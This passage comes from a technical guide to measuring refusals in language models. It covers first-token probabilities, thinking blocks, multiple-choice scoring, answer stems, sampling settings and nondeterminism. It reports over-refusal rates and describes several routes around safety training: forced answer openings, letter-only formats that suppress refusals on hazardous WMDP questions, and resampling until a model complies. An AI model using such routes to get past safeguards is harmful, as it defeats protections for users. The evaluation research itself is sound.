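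The distribution may not work even though the representation did. The model computes its logits from the representation at the same position, and they far outnumber the values in it, so the complete list of logits should retain nearly all of the information. But much of that information could lie in small differences between thousands of unlikely tokens, which a top-20 list would omit. An evaluator using this position needs to train a classifier on the whole distribution or on the representation, and test it on labeled final answers.

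Ri and colleagues also studied how the outcome depends on the rest of the thinking. They sampled eight thinking blocks for each prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and generated eight final answers from each cut and from the full block. If q is the share of refusals among eight answers, their measure is

4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2 for every model. If all the cuts were equally mixed, 0.2 would mean that about 5% of answers differed from the majority.

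The researchers conclude that later thinking rarely changes the outcome. However, the model seems to give its final answer immediately after each cut in its thinking. If so, the agreement between these answers shows that the first 20% of the thinking is enough to fix an immediate answer, but the remaining 80% might still have led to a different one.

Another experiment looked later in the thinking, using three language models to label each sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward an answer, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of thinking blocks changed direction at least once. The researchers generated 100 final answers from just before and just after each change, and found no statistically significant difference in the refusal rate for 71% to 92% of the changes. About three-quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. This supports the conclusion that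 much of the apparent deliberation has little effect, at least in models of this size (the largest of the four has about 20 billion parameters).

### How far to trust the empty-block reading

Evaluators can learn most by comparing replies to the same prompts with and without thinking. Ri and colleagues generated 32 replies to each prompt in each setting and recorded whether most were refusals. This majority label was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Even if a reading taken after an empty thinking block perfectly predicted the label without thinking, it would be wrong about the label with thinking for 3% to 30% of prompts.

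High agreement is also easy to reach when refusals are rare. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B refused 6% of the harmless prompts, so a rule that always predicted the model would answer would be right about 94% of the time. Majority labels also don't show how much a prompt's refusal rate changes. The label stays the same if the rate rises from 55% to 95%, but changes if the rate falls from 52% to 48%.

The errors do not cancel out across a benchmark because thinking tends to shift a model's refusal rate in one direction. It mostly made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning answer more often, and it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more often. If thinking turns 10% of prompts from refusals into answers and none the other way, a reading taken after an empty thinking block will overstate the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, however many prompts the evaluator tests.

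The empty-block reading is good enough to pick out prompts for closer study. Evaluators should not report it as the refusal rate of a model that thinks unless they have compared the two settings on that model and found little difference.

### Evidence that thinking changes refusals

Ri and colleagues found no model in which thinking consistently improved behavior on both harmful and harmless prompts. Results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's safety tests, are more favorable to thinking. Anthropic tested four models with and without extended thinking on 70,000 difficult harmful prompts and 70,000 difficult harmless ones.

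| Model | Harmless prompts refused: default | With thinking | Harmful prompts with an unsafe reply: default | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.69% | 5.32% | 1.56% | 1.65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.15% | 4.87% | 0.95% | 1.81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.95% | 0.71% | 0.87% | 0.58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.89% | 0.75% |

Thinking reduced over-refusal in all four models. Sonnet 4.5, for example, over-refused more than twice as often when tested without thinking. Thinking also reduced unsafe replies from both Opus models, but it nearly doubled them in Haiku 4.5.

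A published refusal rate may also combine results with thinking on and off. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 averages the two for Sonnet and Opus models, but reports only results with thinking on for Fable and Mythos models, whose thinking can't be turned off. This difference could explain part of the gap between Sonnet 5's over-refusal rate of 0.59% and Fable 5's 0.01%.

Other results show little overall change. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, turning on reasoning changed the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts by at most 1.5 percentage points in each of four models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3). But changes on individual prompts can offset each other. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 80% to 100% on privacy requests and fell from 70% to 38% on requests about weapons of mass destruction. Each category had only about ten prompts, and each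 prompt got one reply per setting, so some of the change is due to chance.

Thinking seems to have a clearer effect when a model should decline because it can't answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) gave 13 models unanswerable questions with thinking on and off. Without retrieved documents, thinking lowered the share of questions correctly declined by an average of 14 percentage points. With documents, thinking raised that share by 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points in the other seven models. *UtilityBench* (2026) similarly found that thinking helped Qwen3.7 Plus with answerable questions but lowered its accuracy from 84.9% to 76.4% on questions it should refuse.

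These comparisons don't show whether different thinking on the same prompt leads to different outcomes. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five thinking blocks for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each block, then scored how fully each answer complied. In all four models tested, the scores varied less among answers from the same block than among all the answers to a prompt. For some prompts, the choice of block accounted for almost all the variation.

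In the DeepSeek model based on Llama, the first sentence of the thinking could decide whether the model complied. On a request for help with identity theft, the model refused in all 15 attempts when its thinking began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". When it began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1. Both sentences start with the same words, so an evaluator who read only the first token could not tell them apart.

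Yang and colleagues forced the same model to begin its thinking with the token "Safety", and unsafe replies to one set of harmful requests fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. This shows that the start of the thinking can affect refusals, but not how often it does in normal use, because the model would almost never choose this opening on its own.

These findings are compatible with the accuracy of the probe in Ri and colleagues' study. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, a model always refuses 35, always answers 35, and is equally likely to refuse or answer the other 30, depending on its thinking. A probe that could only identify each prompt's group would have an AUROC of 0.955 and a balanced accuracy of 85%. Both figures are close to the best results in the study, even though the outcome depends on the model's thinking for 30 of the prompts.

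### Averaging over thinking blocks

As with a decision word that follows a written assessment, the overall probability of each answer opening is a weighted average over everything the model might write first. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling thinking blocks:

1. Have the model write N complete thinking blocks, using the sampling settings under study.
2. After each block, add the closing marker and any line breaks that normally come before the answer.
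3. Run one pass and record the first-token distribution of the answer.
4. Average each token's probability over the N blocks.
5. Report the spread between blocks along with the average.

Suppose an evaluator does this for the Python question with five blocks and gets these invented results.

| Thinking block | Main point of the reasoning | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A process is a running program | 0.02 |
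| 2 | The user needs a command | 0.03 |
| 3 | "Kill" could indicate violence | 0.97 |
| 4 | This is a common programming task | 0.01 |
| 5 | The operating system matters | 0.02 |
| Average | | 0.21 |

If "I" has a probability of 0.92 after an empty thinking block, as in the original example, that reading would greatly overestimate the refusal rate here. A reading taken after a single real thinking block would be close to either zero or one.

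The evaluator should average probabilities, not log-probabilities. Averaging the log-probabilities in this example and converting back gives 0.04 instead of 0.21, because it reduces the third block's influence.

Five blocks are too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error (the standard deviation of the five readings divided by the square root of 5) is 0.19, almost as large as the average. With 100 blocks that vary in the same way, the standard error would be about 0.04.

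If each thinking block almost completely determines the outcome, sampling more answers from the same block adds little, so it is better to sample new blocks. Reading the probability of "I" is then hardly more precise than writing one answer per block and labeling it, though it still saves the tokens those answers would use. Most of the tokens go to the thinking. At 1,000 tokens per block, 100 blocks take 100,000 tokens for a single prompt, while reading the probability after an empty block takes one forward pass.

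The evaluator also needs to build the refusal-token set from answers that follow real thinking, because thinking can change how a model words its refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9% with reasoning on, while GPT-5.3's rose from 9.1% to 14.7%.

Some thinking blocks may reach the token limit before they end. Ri and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens, then inserted the closing marker in any unfinished block and had the model answer. They did this for at most 0.88% of replies. Discarding unfinished blocks could bias the average if the model thinks longest about the prompts it finds hardest to classify, so the evaluator should keep them and report how many there were.

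If an API returns no log-probabilities when thinking is on, sampling replies and counting the refusals still gives an estimate of the refusal rate. This estimate already averages over the thinking, because the model generates a new thinking block for each reply. For a refusal rate near 0.21, 100 labeled replies give a standard error of about 0.04. Reading the first-token probabilities after 100 thinking blocks would give the same standard error if each block fully determines whether the model refuses.

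## When the first token disagrees with the finished answer

Evaluators often score multiple-choice benchmarks from the first-token distribution. The scoring software compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply and records the most probable letter as the model's answer, even if nearly all the probability lies on "I" or "Sure". The recorded answer can therefore differ from the one the model would write.

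### How a refusal can count as answer C

In an invented example, a survey question asks whether taxes on large companies are (A) too high, (B) about right, (C) too low or (D) hard to judge. The model has this first-token distribution:

| First token | Probability | Share of the four letters' total |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | Ignored |
| "Sure" | 0.07 | Ignored |
| "C" | 0.012 | 60% |
| "A" | 0.004 | 20% |
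| "B" | 0.003 | 15% |
| "D" | 0.001 | 5% |
| Others | 0.010 | Ignored |

The scored answer is C, but the four letters have a combined probability of only 0.02. If the software rescales their probabilities to add up to one, C gets 0.60, which looks like a fairly clear preference. The greedy reply is "I don't have personal opinions, so I can't pick one of these", and a user who asked the question 100 times would see about one reply that began with "C".

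A reply can start with a letter that isn't meant as an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

### Mismatch in Llama 2 and Mistral models

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the scored answer differs from the written one. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions about public issues, and asked each question ten times with the options in a different order. To find the choice in each written reply, they trained a classifier on replies they had labeled by hand. It was 99% accurate on replies held back for testing.

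For the Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate between the first token and the finished answer fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, but a considerable part had other causes. The smallest model refused as many as 51.4% of the questions, while first-token scoring usually recorded an opinion.

Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not remove it. Showing them a sample question that ended "Answer: C" increased the mismatch in most of them. With that sample, the largest Llama 2 model's scored answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

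The researchers also used MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with an instruction to give only a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

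Comparing only the accuracies does not show most of the disagreement between the two methods. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the methods disagreed on about half of the questions, but the measured accuracies differed by only 6.1 percentage points because each method was sometimes right where the other was wrong.

In a follow-up study, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how stable first-token answers and finished answers are when the question changes slightly. They added typos to MMLU questions, swapped letters and words, and shuffled the options. They then computed the entropy of each model's answers over repeated runs. The entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if the model splits evenly between two answers.

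| Model | Typos: first token | Typos: text | Option order: first token | Option order: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The written answers were more stable than the first-token answers in models where the two often disagreed. In Mistral, they disagreed only 10.2% of the time and were about equally stable.

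A model that refuses every time is consistent, so stability alone is not a sign of quality. Llama 2 7B, for example, refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios. But refusals can't explain the whole difference, because Gemma's written answers were also more stable even though it rarely gave an answer outside the listed options.

Some of the disagreement came from reading the wrong position. Llama 2 models always began with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". When the researchers read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, the scored answers became slightly more stable but were still less stable than the written ones.

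### Supplying the start of the answer

Cappelletti and colleagues found the same problem in a successor to Llama 2, Llama-3.1-8B, whose most probable first token was a valid answer letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. To fix this, they began the model's reply with a forced opening, also called an answer stem, that read "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They then compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the next position.

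| Model | Valid top token: no stem | With stem | Accuracy: no stem | With stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

The accuracy columns compare only the four letters, as ordinary first-token scoring does. Prompting the model for only a letter was less reliable than supplying a stem, and it reduced Mistral-Nemo's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%.

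On three benchmarks, scoring with a stem was often about as accurate as having the model write a full reply and using a classifier to extract its choice. This compares overall accuracy, so it could hide disagreement on individual questions, as the Llama 2 accuracies did.

Phi-4 had the highest accuracy in the table, although its top token was usually not a valid letter even with the stem. A model can therefore rank the letters correctly even when it is about to write something else. A low probability for the letters is a reason to check the score, but it does not prove the score wrong.

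*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where the score did fail. The prompt included a quoted reading-comprehension question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The model had to estimate how many of 100 readers, given only a short note about the passage, would answer that question correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. Qwen3-4B often began by answering the quoted question. In one example it wrote "A" and then, on the next line, "50".

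The researchers measured the option mass, which is the total probability of the allowed options' first tokens:

μ = Σ p(t),

where the sum runs over the different tokens t that can begin an allowed option. In the tax example, μ is 0.02. For Qwen3-4B it was typically about 3 in a quadrillion, but the software still rescaled the five numbers and returned a forecast. When the researchers deleted the quoted instruction, the three Qwen3 models in this test no longer put an answer letter first.

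All nine models tested with the original prompt had a median option mass below 0.5. The stem "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised all nine medians above 0.5. It also made the forecasts more informative. For three Qwen3 models, the average AUROC for predicting whether the reader would be correct rose from 0.493, which is no better than chance, to 0.615. But the forecasts were still poor. Their average squared error was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%.

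The same paper includes a case where a tiny option mass did little harm. A software library for estimating models' confidence prompted Qwen3 models to judge whether their own answers were true. On trivia questions, "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most 5 in 100 million. The probability of "True" alone was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but comparing it with the probability of "False" distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.860.

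Answers can remain unstable even with a stem. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models predict people's answers to political surveys. They wrote the options as letters or as full text, in original or reversed order, and measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token scoring, 0.32 with the stem "My answer is", and 0.74 when the model had to write one of the full options in a fixed data format.

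Ahnert and colleagues advise against scoring such surveys by token probabilities. Their main test measured how well the predictions matched real people's answers, so it does not show how often a scored answer differs from the model's own reply. The low agreement between versions is a problem for either purpose.

A more basic problem for anyone studying refusals is that a stem such as "my answer is" makes a refusal much less natural. Attackers used forced openings to get past safety training before evaluators adopted them for multiple-choice tests. In the tax example, a stem might raise the probability of C from 0.012 to 0.70, but this would only describe what the model chooses once it has started to answer, and most users would still get a refusal.

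### When the answer format removes the refusal

The multiple-choice format can also change what the model writes. Epifantsev and colleagues compared two versions of the 3,668 questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. One version had four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter. The other was open-ended, with 830 questions reworded to make sense without the options.

One study sampled ten open-ended replies per question from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen3-8B, and searched them for refusal phrases. In the multiple-choice version, it counted a refusal whenever the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was not A, B, C or D. It found almost none, even on questions that Llama refused more than half the time in open-ended form. Llama was also about as likely to choose the correct option on those questions as on questions it never refused.

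This problem differs from the mismatch in *My Answer is C*, where the software picked a letter that the model often did not write. Here the letter was the most probable start of the reply, so reading the finished reply would not reveal a hidden refusal. An evaluator has to ask the open-ended question to find out whether the model would refuse it.

The researchers used a tuned lens to see when each model settles on its first token. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a tuned lens translates the activations at each layer into token probabilities, which show roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there.

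In multiple-choice prompts, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The probability of refusal tokens stayed near zero throughout, whether or not the model refused the open-ended version of the question. In open-ended prompts, the probability of refusal tokens rose gradually, starting around layer 11 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen, and rose further on questions the model usually refused.

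For a second measurement, the researchers used cosine similarity to compare each prompt's activations at layer 11 of Llama with the refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that separates refused prompts from answered ones.

| Prompt | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless comparison prompts | About 0.03 |
| WMDP, multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
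| Harmful comparison prompts | About 0.34 |

Llama usually refused the questions in the WMDP rows when they were open-ended. When the prompt included answer options and an instruction to reply with a letter, its activations looked almost like those for harmless requests.

These measurements show that the two formats look different inside the model, but not what causes the difference. To look for the cause, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers changed little.

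This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is modest. Without the letter instruction, "I" had a probability of about 0.5 on such questions, so disabling the ten heads restored only about a tenth of that. Telling the model that the question was multiple choice, without demanding a bare letter, left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The demand for a letter therefore seems to cause most of the drop.

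The letter instruction affected Qwen3-8B's first token in the same way as Llama's, but the attention-head explanation has support only in Llama. When the researchers disabled the corresponding heads in Qwen, the probability of the correct letter barely changed and refusals did not reappear. Qwen's similarities to the refusal direction were also close to zero in both formats. Qwen refused few of the questions, so these comparisons rest on only 40 that it answered correctly in multiple choice and 27 that it got wrong.

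### Replies that change course

Outside multiple-choice tests, the first token can mislead because the reply may change direction, as when a model apologizes and then does what the user asked. Labeling replies by what they deliver as a whole avoids this error. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, had two judge models label replies this way as complied, partial, refused or clarify. A reply counted as compliance only if both judges labeled it complied, so non-compliance included partial answers, requests for clarification and disagreements between the judges as well as refusals. A low compliance rate therefore doesn't imply an equally high refusal rate.

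The opposite change, from apparent compliance to refusal, seems to be rare in the models that Howard and colleagues tested. Their list of openings missed about 8% of refusals on average, and only 4.3% of those missed refusals, or roughly 0.4% of all refusals, began as if to comply. However, the researchers stopped every reply at 128 tokens, so they would not have seen any later change.

Some replies are hard to classify as either refusals or answers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* has a separate label for explanatory text that comes before a refusal, which could make the reply look like an answer at first. It also distinguishes replies that only offer to help with something else from those that provide the alternative. An evaluator can use these labels to see why a first-token score was wrong.

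### When first-token scoring is worth using

First-token scoring is still attractive because it needs only one pass per question and no judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, includes three scoring methods that compare probabilities, one of them based on answer letters. The results it reports, however, use only written replies.

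The method is also repeatable, because the same prompt gives the same probabilities apart from rounding, while sampled replies vary from run to run. The model may still favor a particular letter, but an evaluator can reduce the effect by rotating the options so that each one appears once under every letter, then averaging each option's probabilities. With four options, this takes four passes.

The case for using first-token probabilities is strongest for base models. *Look at the Text* explains that these models follow instructions poorly, so their written answers can be impossible to interpret. Comparing the probabilities of the options at least gives an answer. Missed refusals are also less of a concern, because base models have not had the safety training that teaches a model to open with a refusal.

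For chat models, the method can work well when the question is factual and the model usually begins with a letter. Mistral 7B v0.2 and Mixtral nearly met these conditions on MMLU, where their accuracies by first token and by text differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Some APIs also return enough tokens to compare the answer letters. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, found that GPT-4o's top 20 tokens consistently included them.

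### Checking a multiple-choice score

An evaluator can find most of these errors with a small sample of complete replies.

1. Compute the option mass for every question. Report the median and the share of questions below 0.5, and look at the most probable token on some of those questions.
2. Check that the options begin with different tokens in the actual prompt. Guo and colleagues found that putting a space before each of five numerical ratings raised Qwen3-4B's option mass to 0.994, but the space had become the first token of all five. The score could no longer distinguish between them.
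3. If the option mass is low, try an answer stem and repeat the first two checks. Report the result with the stem separately.
4. Generate complete replies to a few hundred questions without a stem. Label each one as a choice of a particular option, a refusal, or neither, and compare it with the scored answer.
5. If the questions are meant to test safety, also ask them in open-ended form.

Judge models can do the labeling, but a person should check some of the labels. Howard and colleagues compared the majority label from three judge models with that from three people on 50 replies, and the labels matched on 45. In the other five, the judge models' majority label was "refusal" and the people's was not.

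Suppose the fourth check gives these invented results for 200 questions.

| Written reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the scored option | 140 | 70% |
| Chooses another option | 16 | 8% |
| Refuses | 36 | 18% |
| Chooses nothing | 8 | 4% |

The scored answer agrees with the finished answer in 70% of all replies and in 90% of the 156 replies that choose an option, so it is a good guide to which option the model picks when it picks one. Refusals account for 36 of the 60 disagreements, and a better stem would hide these refusals.

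Accuracy also depends on how the evaluator treats refusals. If the model chose an option on 156 of 200 questions and 117 of those choices are correct, its accuracy is 75% on the questions it answered and 58.5% on all questions. Reporting both figures with the refusal rate lets readers see whether a model scores low because it answers incorrectly or because it refuses.

The first-token distribution can help here too, if the evaluator saves all of it. In the tax example, multiple-choice scoring discards the 0.90 probability on "I", which a refusal score would use. The same pass can supply both the multiple-choice score and the refusal score, provided the evaluator has checked the refusal score against complete replies.

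## How sampling settings change the refusals an evaluator sees

An evaluator checks a first-token score against complete replies, but those replies depend on the sampling settings as well as the model. Two evaluators who send the same request to the same model can record different refusal rates because one used greedy decoding and the other sampled at a temperature of 1.

### Temperature and truncation

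Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T).

If one token is r times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is r^(1/T) times as probable at temperature T. Temperatures below 1 therefore widen the relative gaps between token probabilities and temperatures above 1 narrow them, but the tokens stay in the same order. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1 (unless there is a tie), so software usually treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

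Truncation keeps a set S of tokens and gives every other token a probability of zero. The tokens in S then have the probabilities

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w),

where the sum runs over the tokens w in S. Top-k chooses S by rank and top-p by combined probability, as described earlier. Min-p keeps every token with p(v) ≥ m × p_max, where p_max is the probability of the top token and m is a setting between 0 and 1.

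Nguyen, Baker and colleagues introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and recommend an m of 0.05 to 0.1. In one of their examples, a model predicts the next word of a sentence about rainbows that ends "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3%, which fell to 34.4% at a temperature of 3. Top-p raised it only to 38.2%, because the distribution was so flat that top-p had to keep many unlikely tokens to reach the required total. Min-p raised it to 80.9% by keeping only "light" and "sunlight". *Top-H Decoding* (2025) notes as a weakness that min-p's threshold depends only on the top token and ignores the shape of the rest of the distribution.

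### The Python example under different settings

The table applies these formulas to the first token of the reply to "How do I kill a Python process?"

| Settings | "I" | "To" | "It" | 100 others in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |
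| Temperature 2 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 2, top-k 3 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model and the same logits, but an evaluator who saw only the fifth row might conclude that the model has no clear preference. At a temperature of 2, most of the probability that "I" loses goes to the 100 minor tokens. Each is still unlikely, but together they are slightly more probable than "I".

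Programs also apply the settings in different orders. vLLM applies the temperature before it truncates, and Transformers does the same with min-p, according to Nguyen and colleagues. llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, has by default truncated first and applied the temperature last. The order doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because temperature doesn't change their ranking, but it can matter a lot for the other two rules. The next table gives the probability of "I" at a temperature of 2.

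| Truncation rule | Temperature first | Truncation first |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.46 (80 tokens kept) | 1 (only "I" kept) |
| Min-p 0.1 | 0.72 (3 tokens kept) | 1 (only "I" kept) |

The settings apply to every token, not just the first. "I'm sorry" has a probability of 0.811 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, each of its three tokens becomes more likely, and the probability of the phrase rises to about 0.99. The share of refusals among replies that begin with "I" changes too, so to find the refusal rate under new settings, an evaluator has to generate new continuations under those settings, not just reweight the openings.

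### How often repeated replies get different labels

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary between samples. Four open-weight models each replied 20 times to 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The 20 replies to each prompt came from five random seeds at each of four temperatures, with no truncation. A seed is a number that fixes the software's sequence of random draws. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled all 70,080 replies as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance.

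A prompt flips if its replies do not all get the same label. The table shows the share of prompts that flipped across the five replies at each temperature and across all 20 replies.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
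| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Flip rates rise with the number of replies per prompt, which is one reason the last column is higher than the others. If each reply to a prompt has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label, the prompt flips in 23% of sets of five replies and 64% of sets of 20.

Many flips involve partial compliance. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped when replies were labeled as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The average falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as full compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Stability also varies with the kind of request. The most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 replies for 89.3% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A benchmark with many copyright requests will therefore make a model look less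 stable.

Larsen also tested how often the label of a single reply matches the majority label of five replies to the same prompt at the same temperature. This test used Llama 3.1 8B with a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. A single reply matched the majority 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding, 95.1% at a temperature of 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. At a temperature of 1, the majority label of three replies matched it 94.8% of the time.

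These figures are somewhat too high, because the tested reply is also one of the five that decide the reference label. Even if a prompt led to refusal and full compliance equally often, a reply would match the majority label 69% of the time on average. The 98.7% shows that greedy replies mostly agree with each other, but not that they predict replies at other temperatures.

Larsen concludes from these results that testing each prompt once is unreliable, which is true for individual prompts but less so for a benchmark average. One reply per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1, gives an unbiased estimate of the average refusal rate at that temperature. Even if a fifth of the 876 prompts had an even chance of refusal or compliance and the rest never varied, the standard error from sampling would be only 0.8 percentage points. For a fixed total number of replies, testing more prompts is usually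 better than repeating the same ones, unless the evaluator needs to know which prompts are unstable.

An attacker can also repeat a request until the model complies. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, at least one of the 20 replies fully complied. For the median combination in this group, an attacker would need two tries on average.

### Why labels change at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, yet between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts flipped at a temperature of 0. Larsen found that all five greedy replies had identical text for 73.4% of prompts with Llama but only 17.6% with Qwen2.5.

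The differences between the texts start with rounding, which makes the total of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the additions. The same batch always gives the same result, but a user can't control how many other requests arrive at the same time.

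In a test with Qwen3-235B, 1,000 greedy replies to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" included 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". This is mildly reassuring for first-token readings, because small numerical differences have more chances to change a long reply than its first token.

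The probabilities themselves also vary slightly. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside different batches of other prompts and recorded the ten most probable tokens at each position. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The largest changes were in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

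The softmax function explains this pattern. If a token's logit changes by a small amount δ and the others stay the same, its probability changes by about

p(1 − p)δ,

which is largest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. A change of 0.125, the bfloat16 rounding step described earlier, would move "I" by about 0.009 from 0.92, but it would move a token with a probability of 0.5 by about 0.03. A greedy reply can switch from a refusal to an answer only if two tokens are nearly tied at some position, and this is most likely on borderline requests.

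Studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues found that variation increased as batches grew from 2 to 16 prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that variation in the top token's probability decreased as batches grew from 8 to 32, and was generally higher on four GPUs than on two. It also found that 32-bit arithmetic largely eliminates the variation.

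Another solution is software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 of the Feynman replies were identical. It is slower, though. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab, generating 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, another server program. This mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampled replies repeatable too. A seed alone is not enough because it controls the random draws but not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

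Some flips come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen2.5 gave five identical greedy replies to 154 prompts, and the judge labeled those replies inconsistently for nine of the prompts, or 5.8%. Qwen2.5 had 81 flips at a temperature of 0, so the judge alone caused at least nine of them. If the same rate applied to all 876 prompts, judge noise could account for about 51. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only one of 643 such prompts. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

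Changing the judge also changes the results. Over all 20 replies, Llama's flip rate was 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and 32% with Llama 3.1 70B. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies that both labeled.

### Refusals that disappear at high temperature

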